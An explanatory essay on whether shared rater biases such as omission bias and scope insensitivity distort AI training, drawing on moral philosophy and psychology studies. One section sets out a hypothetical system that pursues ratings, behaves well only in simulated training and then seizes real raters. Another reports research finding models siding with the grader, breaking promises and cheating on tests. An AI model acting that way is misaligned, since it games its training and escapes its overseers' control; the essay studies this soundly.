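Scope insensitivity does not satisfy the condition. If the true value of a rescue is proportional to the number of people saved, but raters add only one point each time that number is multiplied by ten, the gap between score and value grows with the number saved, so no single e fits every case.

This rule does no harm when the options differ only in how many people they save, because the score still rises with the number. It can do harm when they also differ in some other way. Saving a million people scores only 3 points more than saving a thousand, so if the smaller rescue makes a more moving story and raters add 4 points for that, the system will choose it and save 999,000 fewer people. The same 4 points would lead it to save a million people rather than a billion, a loss a thousand times larger.

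On a scale from 0 to 100, no rating can be wrong by more than 100 points, so a limit always exists, but that limit rules nothing out. The proof is useful only when e is small compared with what is at stake, measured in units such as lives.

Another commenter on the dialogue suggests a moral error in the opposite direction. The commenter believes that most people, if asked the highest cost worth paying to save one child from leukaemia, would answer "infinite" because it sounds good. A system that took this literally would give up everything else for one child. The commenter offers no data, and raters might well answer differently if they compared two realistic budgets.

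A system with any of these biases could make very harmful decisions about vaccines or disaster relief. But this differs from the outcome in Yudkowsky's list, because undercounting lives gives a system no reason to deceive or replace its raters.

### Learning a value and learning the rating process

Tyre also suggests that enough examples might solve the problem. He imagines giving a powerful AI system a trillion descriptions of happy situations, such as picnics and enjoyable camping trips, along with near misses, such as a camping trip that someone hated. These examples would not specify one exact concept of happiness, but Tyre does not have an exact concept himself. "We're trying to bound a volume", he says, rather than hit a single point.

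Some of the remaining freedom would be harmless. Tyre would not mind if the system preferred happy people who existed as computer emulations, but he would be horrified if it preferred beings that acted happy without having any conscious experience. He hopes that with enough examples, the system would get every important distinction right.

Wentworth agrees that the system would probably learn a roughly human concept of happiness, and thinks it could do so without any labels. If developers got the system to pursue that concept, he says, things "might turn out alright". But the system would also learn to predict ratings. Whenever happiness and ratings diverged during training, pursuing ratings would earn more reward, so he expects training to produce a system that pursues ratings. Once deployed, it might stage the scenes raters see through a camera, or lock the raters into mechanical suits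 that press the thumbs-up button.

Tyre replies that training would penalize such behaviour. Wentworth answers that developers could penalize it only in a simulation. A system that understood its training would leave the simulated raters alone, because the real raters would mark it down for mistreating simulated ones. Outside the simulation, it could seize the real raters, who would then give it excellent ratings.

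Tyre still has doubts about how the system would develop. Early in training, before it understands the rating process, the system might learn simpler rules such as not hurting people, and these might survive. He admits that his hope requires an awkward amount of generalization. The system would have to learn from examples of stabbing and shooting that it should respect people's bodies, without also inferring that all its examples came from a rating process. Wentworth thinks that general intelligence depends mostly on searching for plans that serve a learned concept, and much less on fixed urges. Tyre points out that GPT-4 was fairly general and, he guesses, closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. He tentatively accepts the argument as a good guess, but expects advanced AI to be surprising.

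Tyre then asks whether the problem would disappear if the raters knew everything. Wentworth says it roughly would, because errors in the ratings are what make pursuing ratings more rewarding than pursuing happiness. But even with perfect ratings, the system could learn to pursue either people's happiness or ratings that indicate happiness. Both goals would lead to the same behavior throughout training but could lead to different behavior afterwards. Tyre notices that this is a separate problem from biased ratings.

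A system could also learn a value with the moral bias built in, such as "harm caused by acting is worse", without aiming at ratings. The table compares three things a system might learn from the vaccine ratings, which average 60 although the target is 70.

| What the system learns to pursue | Score for giving the vaccine | Reason to tamper with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The target value | 70 | No |
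| The value with omission bias built in | 60 | No |
| High ratings | 60 | Yes |

The ratings count against the first possibility but fit the other two equally well. Omission bias can therefore explain why a system would learn a distorted value, but not why it would pursue ratings instead. The same applies to scope insensitivity, which a system could learn as a belief that the number affected matters little.

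In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), training strengthens a motivation to the extent that it causes behaviour that training selects. Training strengthens two motivations equally if they cause the same behaviour, so something else has to determine which one prevails. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one reason to expect systems that aim at reward: reward is a simple goal that works in every training situation. The essay also says that training could instead produce a patchwork of narrower motivations that lead to equally good behaviour, and that reward-seeking systems are "far from certain" to arise.

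### Evidence of systems that follow the grader

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems aim at what their graders reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Testing this is difficult because, while the grader rewards what the developer wants, a system that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developer. Tyre and Wentworth's all-knowing raters raise the same problem.

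The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. In a late version of the model, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. In an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

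Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training. Its choices between pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. Training that taught a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results make Wentworth's prediction more plausible than it was in 2023, when he and Tyre argued mostly from general principles, but they do not yet show the scenario he described. The versions of o3 had no safety training, the tasks mostly concerned code and promises about code, and nothing in the experiment connects the change to a moral bias that human raters share. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) similarly finds that misbehaviour in current models increasingly resembles an effort to do well in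 training and evaluations, but calls its analysis of where this could lead "inherently speculative".

Raters can share a bias, and a reward model can reproduce it, without any assumption about the system's goals. Yudkowsky's conclusion that biased labels lead to catastrophe therefore also requires that the system come to pursue ratings themselves, keep doing so in situations unlike its training, and be powerful enough to take control of the ratings. These conditions concern how AI systems generalize and what they can do. Omission bias and scope insensitivity do not show that these conditions hold, although stronger optimization can still worsen the damage from a distorted value.

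### Shared errors in automated safety research

Shared human errors could also lead to disaster even if AI systems don't pursue ratings. Some developers plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail catastrophically even if no agent is secretly working against its developers.

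The argument concerns tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more powerful one. If people train agents on these flawed judgments, the agents will make mistakes, and the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss.

The errors also cause problems when someone combines the research into an overall estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system is not secretly pursuing a hidden goal. Together, the papers are strong evidence if they are independent, but they may share an assumption, or reviewers with the same bias may have approved them all.

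As a hypothetical example, suppose ten papers each test a system that is initially equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe system always passes, and an unsafe one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a mistake that lets every system pass. After ten passes, the probability that the system is unsafe is about 9%, and further papers with the same weakness would hardly lower it.

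In most sciences, experiments eventually expose shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light until experiments and a better theory forced them to abandon the idea. Developers of a very powerful AI system might discover a shared mistake only after deploying the system. The paper lists reviewers' shared biases as one of three sources of correlated uncertainty, along with similarities between the AI agents and assumptions common to the research. The biases relevant to its argument are those that affect how people judge evidence, and it does not discuss omission bias or scope insensitivity.

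## The case that a shared judgment is not an error

The optimistic and pessimistic arguments both depend on the assumption that the correct rating in the vaccine example is 70, which makes the raters' average of 60 an error. If the correct rating is 60, the same raters have no shared bias, and a model that predicts 60 has learned the right answer.

Psychologists who call a judgment biased are comparing it with a standard. For omission bias, the standard is that causing a harm is no worse than allowing an equal one when the person's knowledge and intentions are the same. For scope insensitivity, it is that a benefit is worth more when it reaches more people. A critic can reject these standards because they hold a different moral view, or because they believe that people's judgments create moral standards.

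### Doing harm and allowing it

Consequentialists judge a choice only by its consequences, so they think doing harm is no worse than allowing it. Almost all philosophers who reject consequentialism disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Philippa Foot imagined a judge who can prevent a riot that would kill five people only by framing and killing an innocent man. She thought this would be wrong even though more people die if the judge refuses. She argued that a person's right not to be interfered with is generally stronger than their right to be helped.

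Warren Quinn tried to explain why it should be stronger. Suppose others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. The balance of gains and losses, rather than his own wishes, would then always settle what happened to his body. In that case, Quinn wrote, his body "seems rather to belong to the human community".

Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this shows only that people need some protected rights, not why those rights should protect against doing harm rather than, say, against anything that affects the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard answers that someone who does harm imposes on the victim by intruding on what belongs to them. A duty to prevent every harm would also impose on the helper, whose body and possessions would always be at other people's disposal. Woollard concludes that people's bodies and belongings are truly theirs only if others may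 not harm them and they may sometimes decline to help.

James Rachels made the best-known argument on the other side, using a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Most people struggle to see any moral difference, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much justification a harm needs, not how much blame an unjustified harm deserves. The police need less justification to enter a home than a neighbour does, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's.

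In the experiments on omission bias, the tennis player has no justification for making his opponent ill, whether he recommends the dressing or keeps quiet. Someone who accepts Quinn's view can therefore judge him equally bad in both endings, as most of the subjects did. Quinn's view gives little support to the ten who judged him worse for acting.

The vaccine question fits Quinn's argument poorly too. Foot's judge would sacrifice one person for five others. In Ritov and Baron's question, the same child faces both risks, and a vaccine that kills 5 in 10,000 halves the child's chance of dying. A parent who agrees to it is not sacrificing one person for another. Quinn's argument would have more force if an official vaccinated children against their parents' wishes, or if the vaccine endangered one group of children to protect another. Even if these philosophers are right, their arguments justify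 only part of what psychologists call omission bias, and perhaps not the part that the vaccine experiment measured.

A parent might have another reason to hesitate. Some subjects said they would be responsible for a death from the vaccine, but less responsible, or not at all, for a death from the flu. This reason concerns the parent's own position, which matters for whether an AI system should learn it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Frances Kamm's point that reasons based on the victim's moral status arguably apply to machines as well as people, whereas reasons based on the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine that has no experiences. A system trained on parents' judgments could learn their reluctance without being in the position that made it reasonable.

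Psychologists also disagree about how to classify a refusal to cause harm. One group designed dilemmas to separate people who follow a moral rule from people who prefer inaction. *Consequences norms and inaction* argues in response that the preference for inaction is better understood as explaining why people give the rule-following answer than as a separate process. On that account, an experiment cannot sort refusals into principled and biased ones, because the same refusal may be both.

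### Baron's case for judging by consequences

Jonathan Baron, who ran many of the experiments on omission bias, thinks that people who make a moral distinction between acts and omissions are usually mistaken. He says that philosophers who defend the distinction rely on their intuitions about cases, but those intuitions are what is in dispute. In *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, Baron (1994) therefore starts instead by asking which rules a person has reason to want others to follow.

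1. A person who is choosing between moral rules must set aside the moral commitments they already have, since relying on them would assume the answer.
2. What remains is the person's interest in their own goals and their concern for other people's.
3. If others follow a rule against harmful acts only, the person loses their help in cases where it would do more good than it costs.
4. The person therefore has reason to prefer a rule that treats harmful acts and harmful omissions alike.

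Baron applies this to a girl for whom a vaccine would again halve the risk of dying. She wants to live, so she has reason to want everyone else to follow a rule that gets her vaccinated. Someone who withholds the vaccine to avoid causing harm makes her more likely to die. Baron calls this a Golden Rule argument.

He also points out that people often choose the outcome they consider worse. In a study with Jurney, he asked subjects about a 100% tax on gasoline. Of those who would vote against it, 48% thought it would do more good than harm. Most of these said the tax was unfair or would hurt some people. They opposed it because they thought something else mattered more than the consequences, not because they had misjudged them.

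Baron argues that people overextend a useful rule. Harmful acts are usually more deliberate than harmful omissions, so condemning acts more severely usually makes sense. But people also do this when the intentions are identical, much as a student who has learned that the area of a parallelogram is base times height may apply the formula to a trapezoid.

Opponents are most likely to resist the second step, which makes people's goals the only reasons for choosing a moral rule. Baron accepts that the distinction would be justified if people had a non-moral desire not to be harmed by other people's actions in particular, but he doubts that they do. Quinn's man, who wants the final say over his own body, seems to have roughly this desire, and it does not seem unusual.

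The disagreement is therefore sharpest when one person bears a harm for someone else's benefit. In another of Baron's experiments, subjects imagined ruling an island of bean growers and wheat growers and deciding whether to accept a trade offer. Most would not accept any offer that lowered one group's income to raise the other's, even when the loss was a small fraction of the gain and fell on the richer group. Baron considers this a mistake, but someone who believes in strong rights against harm could defend it on principle. Baron's argument is much harder to reject in the girl's case, because the person at risk is also the person who benefits.

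Even Baron's research group accepts that people might make better moral judgments overall by consistently following the distinction between omission and commission than by trying to reason from an ideal standard (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*). They treat this only as a possibility and could not think of a plausible reason why it would be true, but they do not conclude that everyone should stop making the distinction.

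### When people's judgments set the standard

Baron and Quinn disagree about the vaccine's moral status, but both think the question has a correct answer. Some standards instead depend on how people react. A word is offensive in a community because its members find it offensive. An outsider or an unusual member can be wrong about whether a word is offensive, but if nearly everyone in the community finds it offensive, they can hardly all be wrong.

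If moral value works the same way, a judgment that nearly everyone shares cannot be an error, and averaging the ratings leaves exactly the judgment the developer wanted.

This conclusion depends on which judgments set the standard. If the standard is people's first reactions, a thousand quick ratings measure it directly. But people often regret their first reactions, so a more plausible standard is the judgments they would make with accurate information and time to think. Everyone can fall short of that standard at once, by misreading the same confusing question or overlooking the same fact. Agreement among raters would then be evidence about the standard, but it wouldn't guarantee that they had met it.

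The argument also requires people to agree, because a standard made of people's judgments does not settle a question that divides them. In the case of omission bias, people may not agree enough. Spranca and colleagues found in most of their experiments that most subjects did not distinguish between harmful acts and omissions.

### What raters are for

Whether a shared leaning is an error also depends on why the developer asked for the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles a rater can have.

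- **Extension.** Raters stand in for the system's designers, who do not have time to judge every case themselves. OpenAI's researchers described the training of InstructGPT, an early assistant, in this way: "we are aligning to our preferences". They selected raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them.
- **Evidence.** Raters' judgments give the designers reason to believe something. This may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or it may be what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive.
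- **Authority.** Raters decide how the system should behave, much as a small legislature would. Their decision counts because of whom they represent, and designers have reason to follow it even if they disagree.

The table applies these roles to the vaccine ratings, which average 60. The targets are invented for illustration.

| Role of the raters | What the average should match | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
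| Extension | The designers' own rating, if it is 70 | −10 |
| Extension | The designers' own rating, if it is 60 | 0 |
| Evidence about a moral fact | The correct rating, if it is 70 | −10 |
| Evidence about a community's view | The community's average, if it is 60 | 0 |
| Authority | Nothing outside the raters' decision | Not defined |

If raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment, a moral bias shared among the raters is a problem only where the designers would judge differently. If the designers feel the same reluctance to cause harm, the raters have reproduced their judgment correctly. Selecting raters who agree with the designers will not reveal a bias that both groups have, and may make that bias more uniform among the raters.

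A shared bias is fully a distortion only when the ratings are used as evidence about something independent of the raters. The jury theorem assumes this use, and Yudkowsky's talk of predictable errors makes most sense under it. If the ratings are evidence about a community's view, the developer's main worry is whether the raters resemble the community. An omission bias that the whole community has is then part of what the developer is trying to measure.

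When raters have authority, their reluctance to give the vaccine may be a legitimate decision, though not necessarily a wise one, just as a legislature can pass a bad law by a fair vote. Coyne also requires that the raters be a random or representative sample of the public, that the designers consent to their authority, and that the decision be a reasonable view of the matter. Few datasets come from suitably representative raters, because labelling is expensive and developers rely heavily on people who do online piecework. A developer who defends a biased dataset as the public's decision will therefore often lack the mandate to do so. Coyne warns that such claims can make designers seem less responsible when they have in fact kept control.

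The instructions may also leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told its raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, the community's standards or their own opinion. If raters take it differently, their average measures none of these, and nobody can judge its bias without first choosing a target.

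Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each kind of question, and the vaccine case contains at least two kinds. How many children would die is a factual matter, so ratings of an answer's accuracy are evidence. Whether the doctor ought to vaccinate is harder to classify. Coyne thinks raters should not serve as evidence where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the question, but Baron believes he has found such a standard. A developer who chooses the raters' role for this question therefore takes a side on whether such a standard exists.

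### Errors that do not depend on a moral theory

Some errors may be identifiable without choosing between Baron and Quinn. If a person gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question, at least one answer fails to express what the person values. The same seems true if two of a person's judgments contradict each other, or if the person withdraws a judgment after thinking it over.

Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem is the classic example of how wording can change people's choices. A disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, 72% of respondents preferred a plan that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Only 22% of another group preferred the same plan when the researchers described it as one in which 400 people would die. Both descriptions fit the same outcome,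 so we can see a problem here without a moral theory.

Omission bias does not fail this test in the vaccine case, because giving a vaccine and withholding it are different events, and a person who judges them differently is not just reacting to words. Some philosophers have still used the disease problem against the distinction between doing and allowing. They suggest that people weigh a loss more heavily than a missed gain, and that the wording determines whether a death seems like a loss or a missed gain. Kamm replies with the case of a driver who is taking five people to hospital for protection against venomous snakes, and who can arrive in time only by running over someone in the road. Running the person over seems wrong, even though each of the six stands to lose their life.

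Wording may matter more in borderline cases. A doctor who unplugs one patient's respirator to save five others takes an action, but many people would say the doctor let the patient die. Experiments by Cushman and colleagues suggest that people's moral verdict on a case affects whether they call it doing or allowing. Raters' judgments of such cases could well change with the verb in the question.

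The side-by-side test gives even more reason to doubt that omission bias is an error. Spranca and colleagues put the endings of each story next to each other, paid subjects by the hour so that they had no reason to hurry, and asked for written reasons. Many subjects still judged the harmful act to be worse than the omission, including about two-thirds in two of the stories. They gave reasons that fitted their ratings, for example that the tennis player caused the illness in one ending but not in the other. Baron accepts that these subjects are not breaking rules they endorse, and that anyone who calls them mistaken therefore needs a moral theory to say why.

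Scope insensitivity looks harder to defend. In the study of waste-oil ponds, each respondent saw only one number of birds, so nobody had to say that saving 2,000 birds was worth as much as saving 200,000. Someone who saw both numbers would probably offer more for the larger one, or at least feel that they should. If so, the answers people gave to a single number did not express their own values. A respondent who still offered the same amount might explain that the money was a contribution to a good cause, not a price for a certain number of birds. That position would be consistent, but the payment would then not measure what the birds were worth. Foot's and Quinn's arguments do not imply that a hundred times as many deaths should make no difference.

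Ordinary preference labeling does not include this test, because raters do not usually see the same question again with a hundred times as many victims.

Reflection has mixed effects on omission bias. Baron gave subjects a Golden Rule argument, which largely eliminated the bias in vaccination decisions. This is good evidence that many people's reluctance to vaccinate is not a settled value. But the subjects heard only one side of the debate, and a persuasive argument for rights might have changed some of their minds back, at least in dilemmas where one person suffers for another's benefit. The subjects who wrote down their reasons had also reflected, and many of them still distinguished between acts and omissions. Spranca and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a bias as a way of thinking that stops people from achieving their goals, so a bias "can be present even in someone who does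 not acknowledge it after ...". This definition lets them call the distinction a bias whatever their subjects conclude, but they are then no longer neutral between moral theories.

Even tests of consistency involve some judgment about which differences matter. Frisch asked subjects about pairs of situations that researchers treat as equivalent, such as buying and selling the same item, and the subjects often said they were not equivalent. Inconsistency may also do less harm than psychologists tend to assume. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, find little evidence that it harms people, or that people fail to learn to avoid it when it does. Passing the tests proves little by itself, because someone who never counts the deaths of foreigners could be consistent in every wording, even after years of reflection.

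### Removing a bias is a choice of values

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that removing every known cognitive bias from a model would not make it neutral. Their example is a self-driving car that is heading towards three pedestrians and could turn to hit only one. A car with a bias towards inaction would continue straight, while a car without it would turn. Turning is no more neutral, because it puts the number of victims ahead of any objection to causing harm.

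They also consider keeping the biases that work well in practice and removing the rest. Deciding which biases work well requires a view about which outcomes are desirable, and people in different circumstances and cultures will not all agree on that. There is broad agreement, however, that developers should reduce social stereotypes as far as possible.

The same problem arises even for errors that the neutral tests expose. Consistency requires the same answer to both versions of the disease problem, but it does not determine whether that answer should be the certain plan or the gamble. Someone who corrects scope insensitivity must likewise decide how much 200,000 birds are worth compared with 2,000. They could be worth a hundred times as much, or less than that if each additional bird matters a little less than the one before. A test can therefore show that a set of labels contains a mistake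 without showing what the labels should have been. The same difficulty arises more generally when inferring values from inconsistent behaviour.

Dentella and colleagues' argument applies equally to a developer who changes nothing. A car that has learned from human judgments to be reluctant to turn will hit three pedestrians instead of one, and a developer who leaves that reluctance in place is choosing an outcome as much as one who removes it.

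## How widely omission bias and scope insensitivity are shared

An average can be 10 points too low because every rater marks an answer down by 10, or because a quarter of them mark it down by 40 and the rest apply no penalty. In the second case, the biased raters would probably lose a vote. If another quarter marked the answer up by 40, the two biases would cancel out in the average. The effect of averaging on omission bias and scope insensitivity therefore depends on how many people have each bias and how many lean the opposite way.

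### Judging someone who lets harm happen

The experiment in which ten of 33 subjects judged the tennis player worse for recommending the dressing was a follow-up. In the first version, Spranca and colleagues found the bias in a majority of subjects. They gave 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania the tennis story and a second one about Ellen, who sees a car accident, knows that a man from her town caused it, and wants to protect him. In some endings she tells the police that the other driver failed to stop. In others she says nothing, knowing that only her testimony would put the blame on the right man.

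In the tennis story, 37 of the 57 students (65%) rated keeping quiet as less immoral than recommending the dressing. In the accident story, 39 (68%) rated keeping quiet as less immoral than lying. Only one student rated keeping quiet as more immoral in the first story, and none did in the second. Among students who made the distinction, the two ratings differed by an average of about 28 points on a 100-point scale, with a range of 1 to 70.

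In the follow-up, subjects read that the player was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent chose it, and that Ellen was about to lie when she heard the police reach the wrong conclusion by themselves. Of the 35 subjects who saw no difference in intention in at least one story, 12 showed omission bias and none showed the reverse. The share showing the bias fell from two-thirds to one-third, perhaps because the new wording made the bad intention harder to miss. But it could also have fallen because the researchers left out what happened afterwards, or because they asked whether the two endings were equally immoral instead of asking for separate ratings.

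The number of people who show omission bias varies considerably with how researchers ask the question. The direction of the bias matters more for an average, and it is much more stable.

Both experiments showed subjects the endings together. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans on Mechanical Turk, but each person read only one ending of each story. People who read about a harmful action still rated it as more immoral than others rated the matching omission. The gap was 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story, where a standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread.

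These readers also thought the person who acted had intended the harm more, by 0.28 standard deviations in one story and 0.58 in the other. Intention is a good reason to judge someone more harshly, so part of the gap may be a sensible guess about motives. Spranca and colleagues had presented the endings side by side partly to prevent such guesses.

### The size of the effect across studies

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of omission bias by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, combined 49 results from 21 samples. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions about what to do. Some tests suggested that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out null ones, had inflated the estimate, but the effect remained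 after most corrections for this bias.

An earlier version of the analysis, Yeung, Yay and Feldman's conference poster *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, reported a much larger effect of 0.80. Both versions count 21 samples from 13 articles, so the drop probably came from how the researchers selected and combined the results, not from new experiments. The poster also reports that about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Some studies found almost no effect, or the opposite one. Because the results differ so much, their average is a poor guide to what to expect on any particular question.

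The vaccine example assumed a shared bias of 10 points and an individual spread of 20. The estimated bias of 0.45 standard deviations would be 9 points on that scale, so the assumed bias was about the size that experiments find for blame. It may be too large for a decision about what a doctor ought to do.

An effect size does not measure how many people share a bias, however. A gap of 0.45 standard deviations could mean that everyone shifts by that amount, or that 45% of people shift by a full standard deviation and the rest do not shift at all. The counts from Spranca and colleagues suggest something like the second pattern, with one large group who distinguish between acts and omissions and another who rate them the same.

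Omission bias extends beyond stories about injury. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban compared acts and omissions across offences that included theft, cheating, littering, euthanasia and flag-burning. People judged the omission less wrong in every domain where the researchers tested it.

### Choosing between acting and doing nothing

In the tennis and accident stories, subjects compare two people who do equal harm in different ways. But when a rater compares two answers about the vaccine, one course of action leads to fewer deaths than the other, so omission bias changes the rater's choice only if it outweighs the difference in deaths.

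One of Spranca and colleagues' experiments measures both tendencies in the same people. A mechanic called Sam can switch a train that is rolling towards one group of workers onto a track where a second group is working. Subjects ranked four endings, which differed in whether Sam switched the train and whether two or three men ended up at risk. Of the 32 who gave usable answers, 21 (about two-thirds) thought it worse to switch the train towards three men than to leave it heading towards three, and nobody thought the reverse. But the bias was strong enough to outweigh the extra man at risk in only two subjects (about 6%), who ranked leaving three men at risk as better than switching the train towards two. Two more ranked these endings equal.

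A medical experiment in the same paper shows a similar pattern. Forty-eight subjects considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a procedure that prevents this but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Each subject rated both options as a doctor, as the patient and as a public health official. In 19 of 144 comparisons (13%), they preferred to do nothing. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, making the procedure riskier, subjects preferred it in only 3 of 144 (2%). If that 2% measures carelessness, omission bias reversed the preference in about 11% of comparisons.

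The bias is clearer in the ratings than in the choices. On a scale from −100 to 100, people rated treatment by the doctor 91 points above inaction when treatment was safer, and inaction 114 points above treatment when inaction was safer. A preference for inaction narrowed the first gap and widened the second without changing which option most people thought better.

The vaccine experiment seems to contradict this, since most subjects would have refused a vaccine that killed 9 children in 10,000 to prevent a flu that killed 10. Part of the explanation is that the two death rates are close.

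| Choice | Harm from acting | Harm from not acting | Who favoured not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching the train | 2 men at risk | 3 men at risk | 2 of 32 subjects |
| Treating the infection | 15% risk | 20% risk | 19 of 144 comparisons |
| Vaccinating a child | 9 deaths in 10,000 | 10 deaths in 10,000 | Most subjects |

But closeness can't explain the whole difference. The reluctant subjects in the vaccine experiment accepted about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average, so presumably many of them would have refused a vaccine with three-quarters of the risk of the disease. That is the same ratio as in the medical experiment, where refusals were rare. Either people treat a child's death very differently from brain damage, or the way the researchers asked the question affected the answers.

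### The dispute over vaccination

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argue for the second explanation. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults to choose whether to vaccinate when the risks of the disease and the vaccine were balanced. A clear majority in both groups chose to vaccinate. In further experiments, they traced the apparent majority against vaccination in earlier studies to the measures those studies used.

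Ritov and Baron asked for the highest vaccine risk a parent would accept. On this kind of question, nearly every mistake looks like omission bias. If a subject who cares only about survival rounds down, leaves a margin for safety or misunderstands the arithmetic, the answer will be below 10 in 10,000, the disease's death rate. Hardly anyone will err upwards, because that would mean accepting a vaccine deadlier than the disease. The errors therefore lower the average instead of cancelling out, as they would on a balanced scale, and ordinary noise can look like a shared bias.

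Connolly and Reb also question the cause. Their respondents' choices depended on how much regret they expected to feel if vaccinating, or not vaccinating, turned out badly. Some chose to vaccinate to avoid regret, while others refused for the same reason, and few mentioned action or inaction itself when they explained their choices. If Connolly and Reb are right, anticipated regret is common but pushes people in different directions, so much of its effect would cancel out in an average.

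Other research suggests that people expect inaction to feel better than action only when things go badly. Baron and Ritov told 62 Israeli students about two investors who made the same profit, one by keeping their shares and the other by switching. When the other choice would have earned more, 42 students thought the investor who kept the shares would feel better, and 19 chose the one who switched. When the other choice would have earned less, 24 chose the investor who kept the shares and 36 chose the one who switched. A rater who imagines the vaccine killing a child is considering the first kind of case, and a rater who imagines it saving a child is considering the second.

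Baron and Ritov (2004) respond to Connolly and Reb and other critics in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*. Their new experiments still found omission bias, using methods they consider appropriate. They concede that people differ substantially and that some show the opposite bias, toward action. They conclude that omission bias depends mostly on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether they act or stay still. They argue that the bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority of people have it.

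A bias held by only a minority can still matter in practice. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or said they would. These respondents showed more omission bias than the others, even after the researchers allowed for how dangerous each person believed the vaccine to be. We can't tell from this survey how common the bias is among parents in general, because readers of such a magazine are unusual and nearly half of those who received it did not reply. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority, and that they expected to feel more to blame for a side effect than for a disease they had failed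 to prevent.

The vaccine experiments also suggest that small details can change how reluctant people are. In Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012, a reprint of the 1990 study), people became more reluctant when the vaccine's deaths fell within a "risk group" of susceptible children, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group. The bias shrank sharply when subjects read that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu. Two descriptions of the vaccine with identical death rates could therefore produce quite different labels.

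In these experiments, most people show omission bias in some judgments of blame, but only a minority show it in most choices where inaction is clearly more harmful. The bias is not close to universal in either case. On the original vaccine question, with 5 deaths from vaccinating and 10 from not vaccinating, a majority would probably vaccinate, and majority voting would then hide the minority's bias. When the two harms are nearly equal, even a weak bias could plausibly lead a majority to choose inaction.

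### One number at a time

Surveys about scope insensitivity usually show each person a single number, so researchers can't count how many people have the bias. But in the waste-oil pond survey, the average offer barely changed with the number of birds. People offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If their offers had risen in proportion to the number of birds, they would have offered about $8,000 to save 200,000, or as much as they could afford.

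Almost none of the respondents valued the birds in proportion to their number, since even a few who did would have raised the average offer much more. Suppose 1% of respondents would pay $80 for 2,000 birds and $8,000 for 200,000, while everyone else would pay $80 for either. The average offer for 200,000 birds would be 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 8,000, or about $159, nearly double the average for 2,000. In the survey, the average rose by 10%.

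But a person who sees only one figure has no obvious way to tell whether it is large. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the questionnaire also gave the birds as a percentage of their whole population. This was much less than 1% in the smallest version and about 2% in the largest, so respondents who relied on the percentages may have thought all three numbers were small.

Later surveys found less extreme insensitivity. Richard Carson's 1997 review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, found that people offered more for a larger benefit in most of the studies that tested for it. Desvousges, Mathews and Train replied in *Adequate Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (2012) that such a test checks only whether offers rise at all, not whether they rise enough. If people offered $80 for 2,000 birds and $120 for 200,000, a large survey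 would pass the test even though the offer per bird fell from 4 cents to 0.06 cents. Responding too weakly to scope may therefore be very common even though complete insensitivity is uncommon.

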